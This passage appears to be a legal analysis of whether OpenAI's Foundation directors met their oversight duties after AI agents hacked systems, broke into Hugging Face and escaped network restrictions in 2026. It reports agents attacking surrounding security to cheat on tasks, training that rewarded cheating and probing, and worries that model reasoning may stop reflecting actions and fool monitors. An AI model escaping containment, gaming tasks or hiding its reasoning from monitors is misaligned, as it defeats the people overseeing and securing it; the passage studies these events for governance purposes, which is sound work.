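| Was stopping required? | No, unless directors knew more than the public record suggests | A serious response was, but not a complete halt | Only if the directors thought a restart would harm the mission more than waiting |
| Who could have enforced the duty? | In practice nobody, because no outsider knew | The attorneys general of Delaware and California | The same attorneys general, most easily if the restart broke the restructuring agreements |

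### Early July

A halt to testing in early July would have caused little disruption to OpenAI's business and been easy to defend. The agents had just crashed an internal system, and no product launch depended on the research model being tested. If the directors had studied the problem and suspended the tests for a month, the business judgment rule would have protected them. The SSC's clearest power is to hold back a release, but OpenAI was never going to release the model behind most of the attack. The committee would instead have had to require better containment before testing resumed.

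Directors cannot act in bad faith over a danger they don't know about. If the leaders handling the July crash were unaware of the message board, the Foundation's part-time directors probably were too. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs, but a director can be disloyal only by knowingly ignoring them, not by missing them.

A more promising claim would be that the directors, like those in the Blue Bell ice cream case, failed to arrange for such warnings to reach them. OpenAI had the SSC and a plan for responding to AI safety incidents. If staff were supposed to tell the committee about escapes but didn't, the directors would probably win, because they resemble those of AmSouth, the bank whose controls existed but worked badly. If nobody had to tell the committee, the case is much more like Blue Bell. OpenAI has not said whether staff were required to report escapes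 to the committee.

There is some evidence of a wider failure. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee's admission that "related incidents have been happening for a while", and calls the attack foreseeable and avoidable. It probably was avoidable, because stopping the tests after the June alert would have prevented it. But that was a failure by the company's staff, and it counts against the directors only if they knew of the problem or had no working way to find out.

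### Mid-August

By mid-August the directors could not claim ignorance. The attack was public, OpenAI was briefing the SSC, and the company had announced that a model even better at hacking might be nearly ready for release. The directors had to make sure that someone was dealing with the danger.

Besides pausing some training, OpenAI introduced automatic monitoring of a model's reasoning and actions. If the system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Chen later told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training to safety.

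Directors who considered a complete halt had a reasonable argument against it. OpenAI was using the smaller training runs to check whether its new safeguards worked, which it could not have done during a complete halt. But it was running them before it had published its findings about the attack, and only weeks after learning how badly it had misunderstood its own systems. A more cautious board might have waited, but the business judgment rule leaves decisions about the size of a pause to directors.

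OpenAI may have been weakening its oversight at the same time. The Financial Times separately reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said that leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). Neither side disputes that OpenAI had assigned different risks to different senior staff. That arrangement could work well, but it gave the SSC a good reason to ask who was now responsible for the whole assessment.

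The attorneys general could have demanded the committee's records at this point. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena later in August, and other states asked the company to preserve documents, according to Axios. None of these steps is known to have targeted the Foundation's directors.

### August 28

The restart is the hardest of the three decisions to assess because by then the directors had far more information, which included reasons both for and against restarting.

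OpenAI had found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It had also given models extremely difficult hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July attack, tried this in 56% of tests when OpenAI removed its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. A director could reasonably conclude from these results that OpenAI had made real progress.

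However, OpenAI had designed these checks after studying one attack, and it had warned that future incidents might look different. It had also found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for probing systems they were supposed to leave alone. The restarted run also used reinforcement learning. OpenAI was adding rewards for stopping safely when a task was impossible, but it had little time to show that they worked. It had not finished examining why its staff had responded so badly to the early warnings, and in late September it was still checking records of agents' activity back to January.

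A court would judge the directors by what they knew on August 28, so the September escape does not prove that the restart was unlawful. OpenAI admitted that the escape "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions". If someone had told the SSC about that gap in August, the escape would be very damaging evidence. If nobody had found it, the directors could say that they had relied in good faith on the company's security tests.

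Much depends on whether the SSC reviewed the restart. OpenAI had promised to discuss its findings with the committee when it completed its review. It restarted the run two days after publishing those findings, though the committee may well have seen drafts earlier. If the committee questioned the staff, looked at the remaining gaps and agreed to proceed, its decision would be very hard to challenge.

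If management restarted the run without asking the Safety and Security Committee, it may have bypassed the committee's approval right and broken the restructuring agreements, though it is unsettled whether that right covers individual training runs. The directors would face liability only if they knew that management needed their approval and deliberately let the run proceed without it.

### Was the response good enough?

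From July 21 onward, OpenAI's response probably met the directors' legal duty. The company brought in outside investigators, shut down the research model behind most of the attack and accepted delays to its most important work. It paused again when the safeguards failed, and in September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The law requires directors to make an honest effort, and the SSC's oversight of the review is evidence that they did.

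The evidence is much better for the company than for the Foundation. Managers can respond well while directors pay no attention, and OpenAI has published almost nothing about what the SSC asked, refused or changed. "Oversight" could mean that Kolter and his colleagues challenged the investigators every week or just listened to a few presentations. A critic could fairly add that every major safeguard followed an embarrassing incident and that the safeguards for Critical models should have existed before Astra did.

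Competition gives OpenAI's directors only a limited excuse for not pausing. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing, and Axios notes that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training. Directors could honestly worry that a pause would give the lead to companies with similar problems, but it would still have reduced the danger from OpenAI's own tests.

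### What the directors know now

Christiano joined the SSC after the August restart, so his views do not show what the committee believed at the time, but they matter for later decisions, including the October restart. In his September statement, Christiano treated the recent incidents as evidence that training agents to maximize rewards may lead them to undermine human control. He also thought that automated AI research could make models much more capable within months, which would leave less time to correct mistakes. He did not accuse OpenAI of particular failures, and he found the other directors' attitude encouraging.

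His statement makes it hard for the SSC to treat another escape as a minor technical fault, but it does not show that he thinks OpenAI should stop unilaterally. He could vote to resume training without acting in bad faith if he believed the new safeguards were adequate, or that OpenAI could reduce the overall risk more by continuing. A court would want to see how he reached that view, given his own estimate of the risk.

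Many employees also want the industry to slow down. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, reports that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. They are a minority of the company's thousands of employees, but the petition weakens the assumption that staff would unite against a halt as they did against Altman's dismissal. Pachocki has publicly supported coordinated slowdowns. In September Altman told staff that OpenAI might be able to arrange one with other developers, but warned that they could refuse.

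Support for a joint slowdown is weaker evidence than support for a halt at OpenAI alone, because a director may sincerely think that only a joint slowdown would help. But directors who give this as their reason for continuing should be able to show that they pressed management to seek an agreement.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni's letter is more direct evidence because they addressed it to the SSC. OpenAI had just dismissed all three from its safety and alignment staff. They warned that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor and urged OpenAI not to adopt designs that would make this worse while it still relied on monitoring for safety. They also feared that their dismissals would discourage colleagues from raising concerns or working with outside evaluators.

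The fired employees have an obvious interest in defending their conduct. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information, which they dispute, and it answered their letter with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). But their warning about monitoring does not depend on who is right about the dismissals. Korbak had been investigating a drop in how easily OpenAI could monitor the reasoning of Astra-class models. Balesni had been discussing the general problem with board members before he lost his job, so at least some directors seem to have known about it already.

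The warning concerns one of the main safeguards OpenAI used to justify restarting its training. If a model's written reasoning no longer reflects what it is doing, software that reads this reasoning may miss the next escape. Pachocki had told reporters in August that OpenAI designed its training to reduce this risk, and the SSC needed to know whether that design was working.

The recommendation from Korbak and colleagues would justify halting any development that made models harder to monitor before OpenAI had another reliable way to supervise them. They did not ask the committee to stop all training. Directors who received the letter did not have to accept it, but they had time to ask for the monitoring results and get an independent opinion, because the letter was public by October 9, two weeks before OpenAI announced that training had resumed. If they did neither and knowingly let the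 problem continue, a later oversight claim against them would be much stronger than any claim about early July.
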